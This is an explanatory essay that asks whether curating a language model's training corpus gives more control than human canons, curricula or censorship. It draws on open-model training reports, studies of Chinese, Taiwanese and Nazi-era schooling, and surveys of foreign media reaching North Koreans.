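# Whether curating an AI model's training data gives more control than any human canon, curriculum or censorship

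## The claim, and how a model's training differs from an education

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text its developers train it on. Whoever assembles the corpus decides which web pages, books and conversations to include, which to leave out, and which to repeat.

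Churches, ministries and schools have tried for centuries to shape people's outlooks by deciding what they read and learn, with mixed success, because their pupils also had parents, friends and experiences of their own. A language model has none of these when its training starts. Some discussions of AI therefore claim, more often by analogy than by argument, that whoever curates a model's training data controls its outlook more completely than any censor or schoolmaster controlled a person's. The blog post *The Upbringing Problem in AI* summarizes the analogy as "Training is upbringing. Data is environment." It describes leaving text out of a corpus as a deeper form of censorship than blocking a finished model's answers, but gives little evidence for this. Whether the analogy holds depends on how developers make a model and on what, besides the corpus, can shape it.

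### How developers make a language model

A new model starts as a large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the corpus.

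That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose ten documents reach the same point in a sentence about a disputed event, and nine continue with one account and the tenth with another. The ideal predictor gives the two accounts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whichever is true. If a curator includes seven copies of each of the nine documents and only one of the tenth, the split becomes 63 to 1, and the minority account's probability drops below 2 percent even though the curator has deleted nothing. Real models only approximate this ideal, and a repeated copy affects the model less than a new document would, but repetition still shifts the probabilities in this direction.

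*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest public account of how much text a model is trained on and what kinds. It describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the text and code. The pretraining corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read it. Web pages make up 76 percent of the corpus, academic documents 14 percent and computer code 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent.

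The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It filtered out spam, adult sites, documents of odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, making 480 groups in all. The team then trained many tiny models on different blends of topics to find the blend that would do best on test questions. That blend contained far more science and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team included the best text up to seven times and discarded the worst.

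Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on another open model, defines it as continued pretraining aimed at capabilities. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. By the team's own labels, about 57 percent of them were synthetic text (mathematics problems, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning written by a model). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

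Post-training supplies the behaviour. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, the team first used about 2.3 million example answers. This is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. Next came 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, in which the model acts, receives a score, and changes towards what scored well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the stages of Olmo 3 in common units:

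| Stage | Tokens | Approximate size | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 23.7 terabytes | 96.8% |
| Midtraining, including practice on long documents | 150 billion | 600 gigabytes | 2.4% |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 180 gigabytes | 0.7% |

Developers draw the boundaries between stages differently. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper counts 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion in post-training, so the middle stages make up more than a quarter of the total. Post-training accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens for both models, but that share is a poor guide to its influence. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days, their model's score on one test of following instructions rose from 48 to 68.

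Olmo 3 is small, with at most 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model with 550 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA chose the first 15 trillion for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. Outsiders know much less about the strongest commercial models. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers release neither the scripts they use to filter harmful text nor the results.

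After release, a model's parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again, but it can still read new documents. In retrieval, the software around the model supplies documents while it answers, for example from a web search. Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*), can take in 262,144 tokens at once, or roughly 200,000 English words, and Nemotron 3 Ultra can take in a million tokens. These documents can completely change the current answer, but they don't change the parameters, so the next user gets the same model.

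### Canon, curriculum, censorship and curation

A canon is the fixed set of works that a community treats as authoritative and teaches, such as the books of the Bible or the Confucian classics. A curriculum sets out what pupils learn, in which order, and for how many hours. Censorship removes material that people would otherwise have read, as when an authority bans a book or strikes out a passage.

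Curation means deciding what enters a corpus and in what proportion, by filtering, repeating, rewriting or adding text. It covers the work of a canon, censorship and a curriculum, because a developer can favour certain texts, withhold others and fix the order. Engineers at NVIDIA call their two-part sequence a curriculum. A developer also has more control over proportion than a school does. A ministry can set the number of history lessons but not how often a pupil hears about a famine from family.

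### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. A learner can resist a curated body of material only by drawing on something the curator did not choose.
2. Human students always have such outside sources.
3. A language model has almost none.
4. So curating a corpus gives stronger control than any human canon.

To "resist" here means only to end up with beliefs or habits other than those the curator intended. This takes no willpower, and a program can do it. The conclusion is also comparative, so it would still hold even if curators of training data often failed, as long as curators of people failed more.

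Premise 1 fails if the curated material contradicts itself, because a reader can then use one approved book against another without any outside source. Premise 2 is the safest of the three, although the word "always" is open to challenge, since some governments have worked hard to cut their citizens off from every outside source. Premise 3 fails if models have other sources, perhaps documents they read in use or scores that depend on something besides text. Someone who accepts all three premises may still reject the conclusion, because controlling the training data may not control what the model produces. Training combines billions of documents in ways that no developer specifies, just as a librarian who chooses every book does not choose what readers make of them.

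Some serious researchers hold Premise 3, or at least views close to it. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe models as cultural technologies, tools that help people pass on what other people already know, and set aside the usual question of whether models are intelligent agents. The paper's subtitle refers to what children can do that models cannot "(yet)".

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) developed this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that people can perceive a changing world, act on it, build a picture of it and revise that picture as evidence comes in. Writing, print and libraries spread the results but could not do this work themselves, and they put large models in the same category. The models estimate the probabilities of long sequences of words in text that people wrote, which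 produces a summary that permanently loses some detail. Nothing in that process checks a sentence against the thing it describes. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), was blunter in an April note, describing language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi still held this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

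If Farrell and colleagues are right that models learn from what people wrote, a model cannot check its training text against direct observation, as a sceptical pupil can check a textbook. This gives premise 3 real support but does not establish it, because the premise requires that models learn from what *one party chose*. A public library, for example, contains only recorded material but is not a canon.

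Models also have inputs besides the corpus, as Farrell and colleagues themselves point out. Tens of thousands of paid workers rate models' answers, and users supply their own knowledge when they write prompts. Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system might one day test its picture of the world against evidence, but they consider present systems very far from doing so. Reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, a routine stage of training by 2026 even for open models, gives some reason to doubt that last judgement.

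### The dissenters in the corpus

The first objection to the argument is that a corpus drawn from the uncensored web is nothing like a canon, because it also includes dissenters. Alongside the official history of a war, it contains memoirs, pamphlets, forum quarrels and the writings of cranks, and a program that predicts all of this text must learn something of every side. Farrell and colleagues similarly suggest that people could use large models to draw on the diversity of perspectives in the text, for instance by having models that encode different views debate each other.

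The reply describes current practice fairly well. None of the rules Ettinger and colleagues used to filter their web pages depends on whether a page agrees with anyone. Their final mix still drew on more than 3 billion web documents, almost none of which the team could have read. In that sense, they chose the filters and accepted what passed through. The argument is much weaker when applied to a curator who works this way.

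But a view can remain in the training data and nearly vanish from the model's predictions, as the 63-to-1 example shows. Farrell and colleagues worry that culture will become more uniform even without a curator, because large models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. A curator of training data may not need to remove every copy of a forbidden book, whereas a human censor has reason to hunt down the last one because it can still convert a reader.

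The reply also depends on the word "uncensored". It shows that developers have mostly not tried to exclude dissent, but not what would happen if a developer tried. The volume of text would be an obstacle. If a million documents touch on a subject and a filter catches 99.9 percent of them, a thousand get through. Only filtering experiments can settle whether a thousand are enough to teach the subject.

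### Independent sources

So a model may have more sources than premise 3 allows, both inside its corpus and outside it. But another source weakens a curator's control only if someone else controls that source. A pupil who reads a textbook and a newspaper approved by the same authority still has only one curator.

Suppose that each of ten sources has a 90 percent chance of leaving out a certain famine. If ten editors decide separately, the chance that all of them leave it out is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so a learner who reads all ten sources will probably hear of the famine. If one office decides for all ten, the chance that all of them leave it out is 90 percent, the same as for a single source.

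The same test applies to the inputs to a language model. Retrieval from the open web is an outside source, but retrieval from a collection the developer has approved is more of the same curation at a later stage. Paid raters are only partly independent, because they bring their own judgement but the developer hires them and writes their instructions. When a program checks a proof or runs a piece of code, the developer picks the problems but doesn't decide which answers are correct. The independence of synthetic text depends on whose model wrote it. Text from the developer's own earlier model reflects choices the developer already made, while text from another company's model brings in that company's choices too.

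### Five measures

Comparing a catechism with a training corpus requires judging both by the same measures. Five are enough, and the open models provide a small example of each.

The simplest measure of control is the *share of input controlled*, meaning how much of what the learner takes in the curator can screen. For a child, the length of the school day limits this share. For a pretrained model, it starts near 100 percent, but other people can still remove material. Xu and colleagues honour robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawling programs to keep out. They apply it retroactively, so an owner who opts out this year also removes copies from earlier years. This rule removed about 2 percent of one large collection of web pages with images.

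*Independence of the remaining sources* concerns who controls the rest. Ettinger and colleagues had models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek generate a large part of the example answers for their reasoning model, then filtered out reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". The filter suggests that they took this source's independence seriously and could do something about it.

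A curator has *precision* when a change to the material alters only what the curator intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven common filters over samples of the web and counted whose mentions were removed along with the unwanted text. A filter based on a list of offensive words removed 4.2 percent of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3 percent of those that named Western men. One filter for text quality removed 33 percent of the sentences naming these women and 45 percent of those naming the men, although neither filter was meant to select by gender.

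*Durability* is how much of what a model has learned survives later training on other material. Midtraining raised the larger Olmo 3 base model's combined mathematics score from 48 to 70, and the next stage, in which the model practised on long documents, lowered it to 61. Developers plan for such losses. ZGCM-1's developers took between 9 and 13 percent of their midtraining mix from the earlier pretraining stage so that the model would not lose its breadth. These examples concern skills and general knowledge, and a political conviction might wear off faster or more slowly.

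*Reach*, finally, is whether a curator determines only what the learner knows or also its propensities, the things it tends to do or favour. Developers aim to shape both. NVIDIA's pretraining data includes a small set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by a Qwen model, so some of the corpus's text about right and wrong comes from another company's model. Xu and colleagues published a charter of the principles that Apertus should follow, and trained the smaller of their two new models on it in a separate final stage.

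## School textbooks: China's reform of 2004 to 2010 and Nazi schooling

To measure how much a curriculum alone changes pupils, a researcher would need two groups with the same kinds of parents, friends and newspapers but different textbooks. Such groups are rare because governments often rewrite textbooks after a revolution, a war or a change of ruling party, which also changes what children hear at home. The economist Yuchtman (2023) points out that even when age alone determines whether pupils study the old or the new curriculum, the older and younger pupils have grown up in different environments.

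A Chinese school reform came close to creating the right comparison groups by accident. It gave students one school year apart entirely different politics textbooks, and the change came in different years in different provinces. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the reform in their study *Curriculum and Ideology*.

### China's new politics textbooks

The Chinese government was open about what it wanted. In a 2004 memo, the State Council, the country's highest administrative body, called the moral and ideological education of the young an "important and urgent strategic task". Cantoni and colleagues identified five aims from this memo and related documents. The government wanted students to trust that officials govern under the law, see China as a "socialist democracy" in which citizens take part under the Communist Party's leadership, and accept a large role for the state in the economy.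 It also wanted them to feel they share one nation with China's ethnic minorities, and to care about the environment.

The new books followed these aims closely. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. Mentions of "democracy" rose from 11 to 282, while those of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. One new section contrasted orderly political participation under the Party's leadership with disorderly participation. The university entrance exam changed along with the books, so students had good reason to learn the new material.

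Every province except Shanghai moved from the same old books to the same new ones. Guangdong and three others switched in 2004, and the last group, including Sichuan and Tibet, switched in 2010. Only students who entered high school in the year of the switch or later used the new books. Those a year ahead kept the old ones until they graduated, because their college entrance exam covered the old material.

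Hebei, for example, switched in 2009 and Sichuan in 2010. Suppose that Hebei students who started high school in 2009 trust officials more than those who started in 2008, by 0.3 points on some scale. Some of that gap could come from being younger or from events in the news. But in Sichuan both years used the old books, so if the younger students there are more trusting by 0.1 points, the researchers subtract 0.1 from 0.3 and credit the textbooks with 0.2. Economists call this method difference in differences. Cantoni and colleagues applied it to all the provinces at once with an equation of this form:

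answer = cohort effect + province effect + β × (1 if new textbooks, 0 if old) + individual remainder

The cohort effect accounts for whatever all students of one year share, and the province effect for whatever all students of one province share, so β estimates the effect of the books. The estimate would be wrong if something else had affected Hebei's 2009 entrants but not the year above them or their contemporaries in Sichuan. An earthquake or a new governor, however, would usually affect neighbouring school years alike.

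Richer provinces tended to switch to the new textbooks first, so Cantoni and colleagues checked whether students' attitudes were already changing before the switch. They found almost no sign of this. Attitudes changed with the first year of students to use the new books, and students reported that teaching methods stayed the same.

### Which attitudes moved

In April and May 2013 the researchers emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, and nearly 2,000 of them, or 18.6 percent, completed an online survey. They came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. In 13 of those provinces, which switched in 2007, 2008 or 2009, the sample included some students who had used the old books and others who had used the new ones. When shown pictures of the old and new covers, about 94 percent picked the book that the rollout dates predicted.

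The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' answers spread around the average. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the textbooks had no effect. The stricter p-value allows for unmeasured similarities among students from the same province.

| Outcome | Effect of the new textbooks | p-value | Stricter p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
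| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | 0.006 | 0.062 |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Doubts about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 | 0.067 | 0.190 |
| Scepticism about free markets | +0.19 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | 0.401 | 0.550 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.07 | 0.510 | 0.568 |
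| Support for environmental protection | −0.16 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| Political activity | +0.08 | 0.376 | 0.480 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 | 0.006 | 0.054 |
| Having worked with minority students | +0.01 | 0.957 | 0.926 |

Students' views of government, democracy and markets moved as the government wished, but their views of national identity barely changed. Their attitudes to the environment, if they changed at all, moved in the opposite direction to the one the government wanted. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another official priority, and that the books gave the subject little space. Trust in banks, foreign investors, charities and people in general did not change, so it is unlikely that the new books simply made students more trusting.

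Most of the students who were sceptical of markets would have been sceptical without the new textbooks. Students could answer that a market economy is better than any other system, that a planned economy is sometimes better, or that the choice makes no difference to people like them. Cantoni and colleagues counted anyone who did not choose the market as sceptical, a broad definition that 69.7 percent of respondents met. The new books raised a student's chance of being sceptical by 8.7 percentage points. Since 68.3 percent of the sample had used them, they account for 0.683 × 8.7, or 5.9 points, of the 69.7. Without the reform, about 63.8 percent would have been sceptical.

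Of every 100 students, then, 64 would have held the view without the new books. The books persuaded about 9 of the other 36. Economists call the share of people without a view whom a message persuades to adopt it the persuasion rate, which here was 24 percent (8.7 divided by 36.2). Estimates for the American television channel Fox News range from 3 to 8 percent. The median rate across all the attitudes and behaviours in the Chinese survey was 8 percent, but more than a quarter of the rates exceeded 20 percent.

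The new books' effect on behaviour is less clear. Students who had used them were 5.5 points less likely to have bought stocks, in line with their doubts about markets. They were not detectably more likely to vote, join the Party or work with minority students. Few had had much chance to take part in politics, since Beijing had last held a local election in 2011, before the first-year students arrived. Cantoni and colleagues therefore used a broader survey of Chinese adults, in which people who trusted local government more were less likely to have joined a protest or refused to pay taxes. From this they calculated that the new books might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. The calculation assumes that trust causes obedience, but the survey shows only a correlation.

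Students who read news on foreign websites less than once a month trusted officials more than other students did, by 0.18 standard deviations. But the new textbooks raised trust by about the same amount in both groups, and having a parent in the Party made no clear difference to the effect. These comparisons are rough, and the margin of error on the website comparison is nearly as large as the textbook effect. Students also chose whether to read foreign news, whereas a later experiment gave Beijing students open internet access at random. Still, these results show no sign that a second source cancels the effect of a textbook, and students who start out more critical of officials may still be influenced by a new one.

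### Elite students and polite answers

Peking University admits students who excelled at school. They probably learned the textbooks better than most, which would exaggerate the effect. They also have a reputation for being unusually liberal and critical of the government, which might make them harder to persuade. Cantoni and colleagues consider both possibilities and lean towards treating their estimates as a lower bound.

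The study's own data give some reason to doubt this. Politics counted for much more in the entrance exam for the humanities track than in the one for the science track. Scepticism about markets rose by 21 points among humanities students but by only 4 among science students, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though trust in officials rose in both groups. If the effect depends on hard study, a sample of the country's best students should overstate it.

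All the attitudes are self-reported, and students may have learned what to say without coming to believe it. The researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys so that they would not look like exam questions, and students answered in private. Many answers were unflattering, and about 65 percent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Cautious students, who would be expected to hide their views, showed no larger effect than risk-takers. It is therefore unlikely that students were merely being polite, though some may still have repeated a phrase they had memorised. As Cantoni and colleagues note, a government that changes what people consider acceptable to say has gained something even if private opinion does not change.

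The statistics are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Five results have ordinary p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, but only two stay below it on the stricter calculation. The researchers also had students take a paper version of the survey round the dormitories to people who had ignored the email, and 347 filled it in. Eight of the twelve effects had the same direction as in the email survey. The effect on doubts about unconstrained democracy reversed, but with so few students that means little. The best-supported finding is greater belief in China's democracy and in honest officials, though the direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size.

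### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Chinese students answered the survey within about four years of leaving school. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of a much more aggressive programme half a century after it ended. From 1933 to 1945, German schools taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum. The Hitler Youth, which children had to join, continued the lessons outside school, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook dealt with race. Radio, books and films carried the same message.

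The German General Social Survey asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Voigtländer and Voth used the answers of about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities. They defined a committed antisemite as someone who chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims for money.

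About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth found that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 percent among everyone else. Some of that gap reflects age, because older Germans in general held more antisemitic views. It shrinks to 3.9 points in a fairer comparison with only those born before 1950. That is still a large difference in people who had lived for five or six decades under governments that rejected Nazi ideas. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the generation that grew up under the regime were not committed antisemites when surveyed.

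Growing up under the Nazis increased antisemitism more in places where antisemitic parties had already had support. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier local attitudes by the average vote for explicitly antisemitic parties in German elections between 1890 and 1912. Where these parties had won no votes, growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed antisemites by an estimated 4.3 percentage points. Each percentage point of the parties' average vote added another 0.4 points, so in a town where they had averaged 10 percent, the estimated effect was 8.3 points, nearly twice as large.

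The study has no comparison group like Sichuan, because every German child of those years grew up under the regime. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, any of which might have affected their views. The local pattern is some evidence against this explanation, since hardship alone would not obviously produce more antisemitism in the places where antisemitic parties had once done well. But it could have done so if embittered parents there blamed Jews for the war.

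The ages also make it harder to attribute the antisemitism to schooling. A child born in 1939 was at most six when the regime fell and had hardly started school. Voigtländer and Voth cite psychological research showing that even preschool children favour their own group, but what such a child absorbed came largely from home or the street. Men born in the 1920s had far more Nazi schooling, yet they were no more likely than other men to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical of them volunteered for army units with very high casualties and did not live to answer a survey. They support this by showing that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s were more likely than other women to be committed antisemites. The explanation is plausible, but it was found after the fact.

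The survey also recorded where people lived when they answered, not where they grew up. If anything, people moving between towns should have blurred the local pattern, so the true effect of local attitudes may be larger.

How much of the effect came from schooling is less certain. Radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party membership per head did not predict where the effect was strongest, so Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of it. Schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, so there are no towns without them to compare. Unlike the Chinese study, which isolates the effect of a textbook, the German one measures the effect of a childhood in which the state controlled nearly everything except the family.

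### When home and school disagree

Voigtländer and Voth interpret the local differences as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit existing beliefs. A simpler possibility is that children in the more hostile towns never heard anyone contradict the teacher. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide". Either way, the regime had not chosen what parents believed, but parents in many towns still helped it. A source outside the curator's control therefore weakens the curator's influence only if it contradicts the curated material.

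A curriculum can change students' views even when it conflicts with their other sources, as it did in Taiwan. A 1997 reform there increased the textbook pages on Taiwan's own history from 16 to 116. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) used a nationally representative survey to compare people born in August with those born in September, who were almost the same age but had used different books because they fell in different school years. Around the age of 20, 61 percent of those who had read the old books called themselves Taiwanese rather than both Taiwanese and Chinese, and the share was 18 percentage points higher among those who had read the new ones. Since 39 percent of the old books' readers did not call themselves only Taiwanese, the persuasion rate was 18 out of 39, or 46 percent. The effect was larger in neighbourhoods where fewer people thought of themselves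 as Taiwanese.

Some of the difference between the two countries' results is arithmetic. A textbook can add at most 20 percentage points where 80 percent of people already hold a view, but up to 60 where only 40 percent do. Committed antisemitism was rare even in the most antisemitic German towns, so it had room to grow everywhere. The beliefs also differ. A Taiwanese teenager who felt both Taiwanese and Chinese could drop one label without quarrelling with anyone, and the new books had little effect on the more divisive question of independence. Hatred of a minority is harder for a child to adopt and probably needs some support from adults.

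A curriculum that attacks the family directly can backfire. Chen and colleagues cite research by Vasiliki Fouka on American schools that banned the German language. Fouka found that children of German immigrants who went through the ban were later more likely to marry other Germans and give their children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

These cases suggest that textbooks have the most effect on questions where the people around a child have weak opinions or none. Few Chinese families probably had a settled view on what makes a democracy "socialist". Parents with firm views can strengthen a textbook's effect or reverse it, and the ministry does not control which happens.

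### School curricula on the five measures

The *share of input controlled* is small for an ordinary curriculum. Three of China's four new politics textbooks total about 172,000 words, which take less than twelve hours to read at 250 words a minute, although students preparing for an exam went over them many times. The Nazi state controlled far more, through youth groups, broadcasting and film as well as schools, but it could not screen what parents said at home.

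*Independence of the remaining sources* varies with the regime. Chinese students had their families and, if they looked for it, foreign news. German children had little besides their families, who had often formed the same prejudices on their own.

*Precision* was fairly good in China. The textbooks raised trust in officials without raising trust in anyone else. But the reform missed two of its five aims, and may have shifted opinion on the environment away from what the government intended.

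How long the effects lasted varied widely. In Taiwan, the gap between readers of the old and new books had closed by about the age of 30. Readers of the new books kept their views, and the others caught up with them as the whole society moved the same way. In Germany, the difference was still visible after more than fifty years, and it may have outlasted the pupils' generation. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, a 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth reported signs that parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children. In a later study, they found that towns where the 1930s generation was most extreme also had more antisemites among people born after 1975 than the old votes alone would predict.

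*Reach* extends to values as well as facts. The new Chinese textbooks made students about 8 percentage points more likely to know that villages elect their heads, and shifted opinions on several questions by at least as much. But they failed to persuade about three-quarters of the students who had preferred free markets, even with a captive audience, a compulsory exam and a government that knew what it wanted.

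## Closed countries: North Korea, and Beijing students given open internet access

Chinese pupils could read foreign news if they looked for it, and German children under the Nazis still heard their parents talk. If people always have some source that the curator did not choose, no canon has ever had the monopoly that a training corpus seems to have over a new model. North Korea is the hardest case for that claim, because its government has tried since 1948 to be the only source. In China, by contrast, a student can get round the censorship for a few dollars a month, and an experiment in Beijing tested what happens when access is free.

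### How North Korea keeps information out

North Korea's information blockade was nearly complete under Kim Il Sung, who ruled until 1994. *The Need for a New US Information Strategy for North Korea* (Kretchun, 2019) describes foreign radio and leaflets as the only readily available sources of outside information. The government also controlled conversation by organising work and housing so that people's dealings with anyone outside their immediate family went through an official body. This gave them few chances to build the trust needed to share a rumour.

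Since 2006 North Korean law has required every radio and television to be fixed to state channels. Owners must register their radios and submit them for inspection, and anyone caught with one that tunes freely risks up to three months in a labour camp, according to *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information*, published on 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center, an American research institute. The state also jams foreign stations by broadcasting noise on their frequencies, and inspectors visit homes at random.

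The famine of the mid-1990s broke North Korea's information blockade. People traded across the Chinese border to survive, and South Korean soap operas came in with the goods. Neighbours stopped informing on each other because nearly everyone was breaking some law, and security officers gained more from bribes than from arrests.

Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, has rebuilt the controls inside people's devices. Almost nobody has internet access. Around 2014 the government added a "signature system" to the country's version of Android. *North Koreans Want External Information, But Kim Jong-Un Seeks to Limit Access*, from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that this system deletes any file without an official digital signature. Another program regularly takes screenshots that the phone's owner cannot delete. Inspectors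 from a unit called Group 109 also check phones, discs and memory sticks in person, often in districts where they know nobody and are harder to bribe.

Kretchun calls the North Korean principle whitelisting, meaning that a phone opens only what the government has approved. China's firewall blocks what the government objects to, so anything the censors overlook gets through. Developers mostly filter web pages for training data the Chinese way, though a corpus built only from approved books would be a whitelist. For the sake of trade, the North Korean government accepted a gap in its system by letting people with phones call and text one another.

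Few observers expected the controls to recover this far. In *A Quiet Opening*, a 2012 study for the US State Department, Kretchun and Kim wrote that "true retrenchment is not possible" because traders would keep bringing in South Korean entertainment. Seven years later, Kretchun judged the new digital censorship system to be perhaps the most complete in the world.

### What gets in anyway

Nobody can run an ordinary opinion poll in North Korea. Researchers question people who have left or, more rarely, reach people inside through secret phone calls. The research firm InterMedia ran several surveys for the American government by questioning people who had left. Unification Media Group, a broadcaster in Seoul, and the news site Daily NK used both methods in a survey they released in February 2023, which The Korea Times' *Survey* describes. The earliest figures come from the Los Angeles Times'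 *North Koreans getting more foreign media than ever, study says* (2012).

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| InterMedia, 2010 | 250 refugees and travellers in China | About a quarter had seen foreign television or heard foreign radio |
| InterMedia, 2018 | 350 people who left between 2016 and 2018 | About a third had listened to foreign radio; 76% had watched foreign DVDs and 62% foreign video on USB drives |
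| Unification Media Group and Daily NK, 2023 | 50 people inside, by phone | 96% had seen foreign content; 2% used it almost every day |
| The same survey | 100 people who left before December 2020 | 25% had used it almost every day |

Most of the foreign content people watch is entertainment. Of the 271 people in the 2018 survey who had seen any, 70 percent had watched South Korean dramas or films, and just over 1 percent had watched international news. But a comedy can contradict the official account of the world in ways neither its writers nor the censors had in mind. In 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025), Hannah Oh, who escaped in 2019, recalls a sitcom in which debt collectors chase a man but nobody punishes his family. In North Korea, she says, the whole family would have been condemned.

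Information from discs and radios also spreads by word of mouth to people who own neither. Almost everyone in InterMedia's early research had learned through rumour of things the state media did not report, and Kretchun and Kim considered word of mouth the most important source of information for most North Koreans.

The effect of foreign media on people's opinions is harder to establish. Kretchun and Kim used a separate 2011 survey of 420 recent defectors and found that those who had seen or heard more foreign media thought better of the outside world. They found no strong link between exposure and opinions of the North Korean government. The first link may run in both directions, since people who already think well of South Korea have more reason to risk watching its dramas.

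### Why nobody knows the national figures

People who leave North Korea differ from people who stay. About 70 percent are women, and a disproportionate number come from the north-east, near the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to find. Foreign media may also be one of the reasons they left. Suppose that a share p of the population has watched foreign video, and that these people are k times as likely to leave as everyone else. Among those who leave, the share who have watched it will be

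kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Nobody knows how many times as likely people who have watched foreign video are to be surveyed as people who haven't. Call this number k. If k is 1, a survey result of 76 percent means that 76 percent of the population has watched foreign video. If k is 4, the same result means 44 percent, and if k is 10, it means 24 percent.

Surveys inside the country have a similar problem. People who answer secret questions from abroad have a way to take the call, trust whoever arranged it and accept the risk of prison, so they can probably get hold of a USB drive too. The samples are also tiny. The 2023 survey included 50 people inside the country, so 96 percent means 48 people and 2 percent means one. In an earlier survey, Beyond Parallel questioned 36 people inside and found that 33 used foreign media at least once a month. It presented this as the first confirmation from within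 the country that exposure is not limited to people who escape. The survey supports that claim but cannot show how common exposure is. The 36 people were not chosen at random, and even a random sample of that size would leave a range of about 78 to 97 percent.

Comparing surveys over time is just as risky. 38 North reports that 77 percent of the 2010 group had a radio that could pick up foreign stations, compared with about one in five of 100 people surveyed inside the country in 2022. The difference could mean inspections worked, or only that the 2010 group included businesspeople who travelled to China. The 77 percent is also hard to reconcile with the quarter who had heard foreign radio, unless it counts only people who owned a radio.

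Radio Free Europe's audience research during the Cold War is one good precedent for trusting such surveys. The station estimated its audience by questioning travellers from Central Europe. After 1989, researchers compared the results with confidential surveys by the communist governments, and the two largely agreed. But many of those travellers presumably went home, which would make them more typical of their compatriots than people who have fled North Korea for good are of theirs.

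The percentages are unreliable, but foreign media have very likely spread widely in North Korea. Surveys with different weaknesses keep finding that most respondents have been exposed to them, and the government acts as if they are widespread. Seoul Shinmun (2026), a South Korean newspaper, described a North Korean army training film, made around 2023 to stop soldiers watching foreign video, that contained many scenes from South Korean and American dramas and films. The army's decision to make the film suggests that some soldiers were already watching foreign video.

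### The tightening since 2020

A North Korean law of December 2020 sets five to ten years of forced labour for watching or keeping South Korean films, and allows the death penalty for distributing large amounts of material from "hostile countries". Another, from 2023, targets South Korean slang and fonts. Enforcement varies widely. Three escapees explained in 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* (2026) that the punishment depends on the material, the offender's family, the time of year and whether the case reaches the top leadership. One recalled a reported case in which children of elite families avoided severe punishment for watching South Korean dramas.

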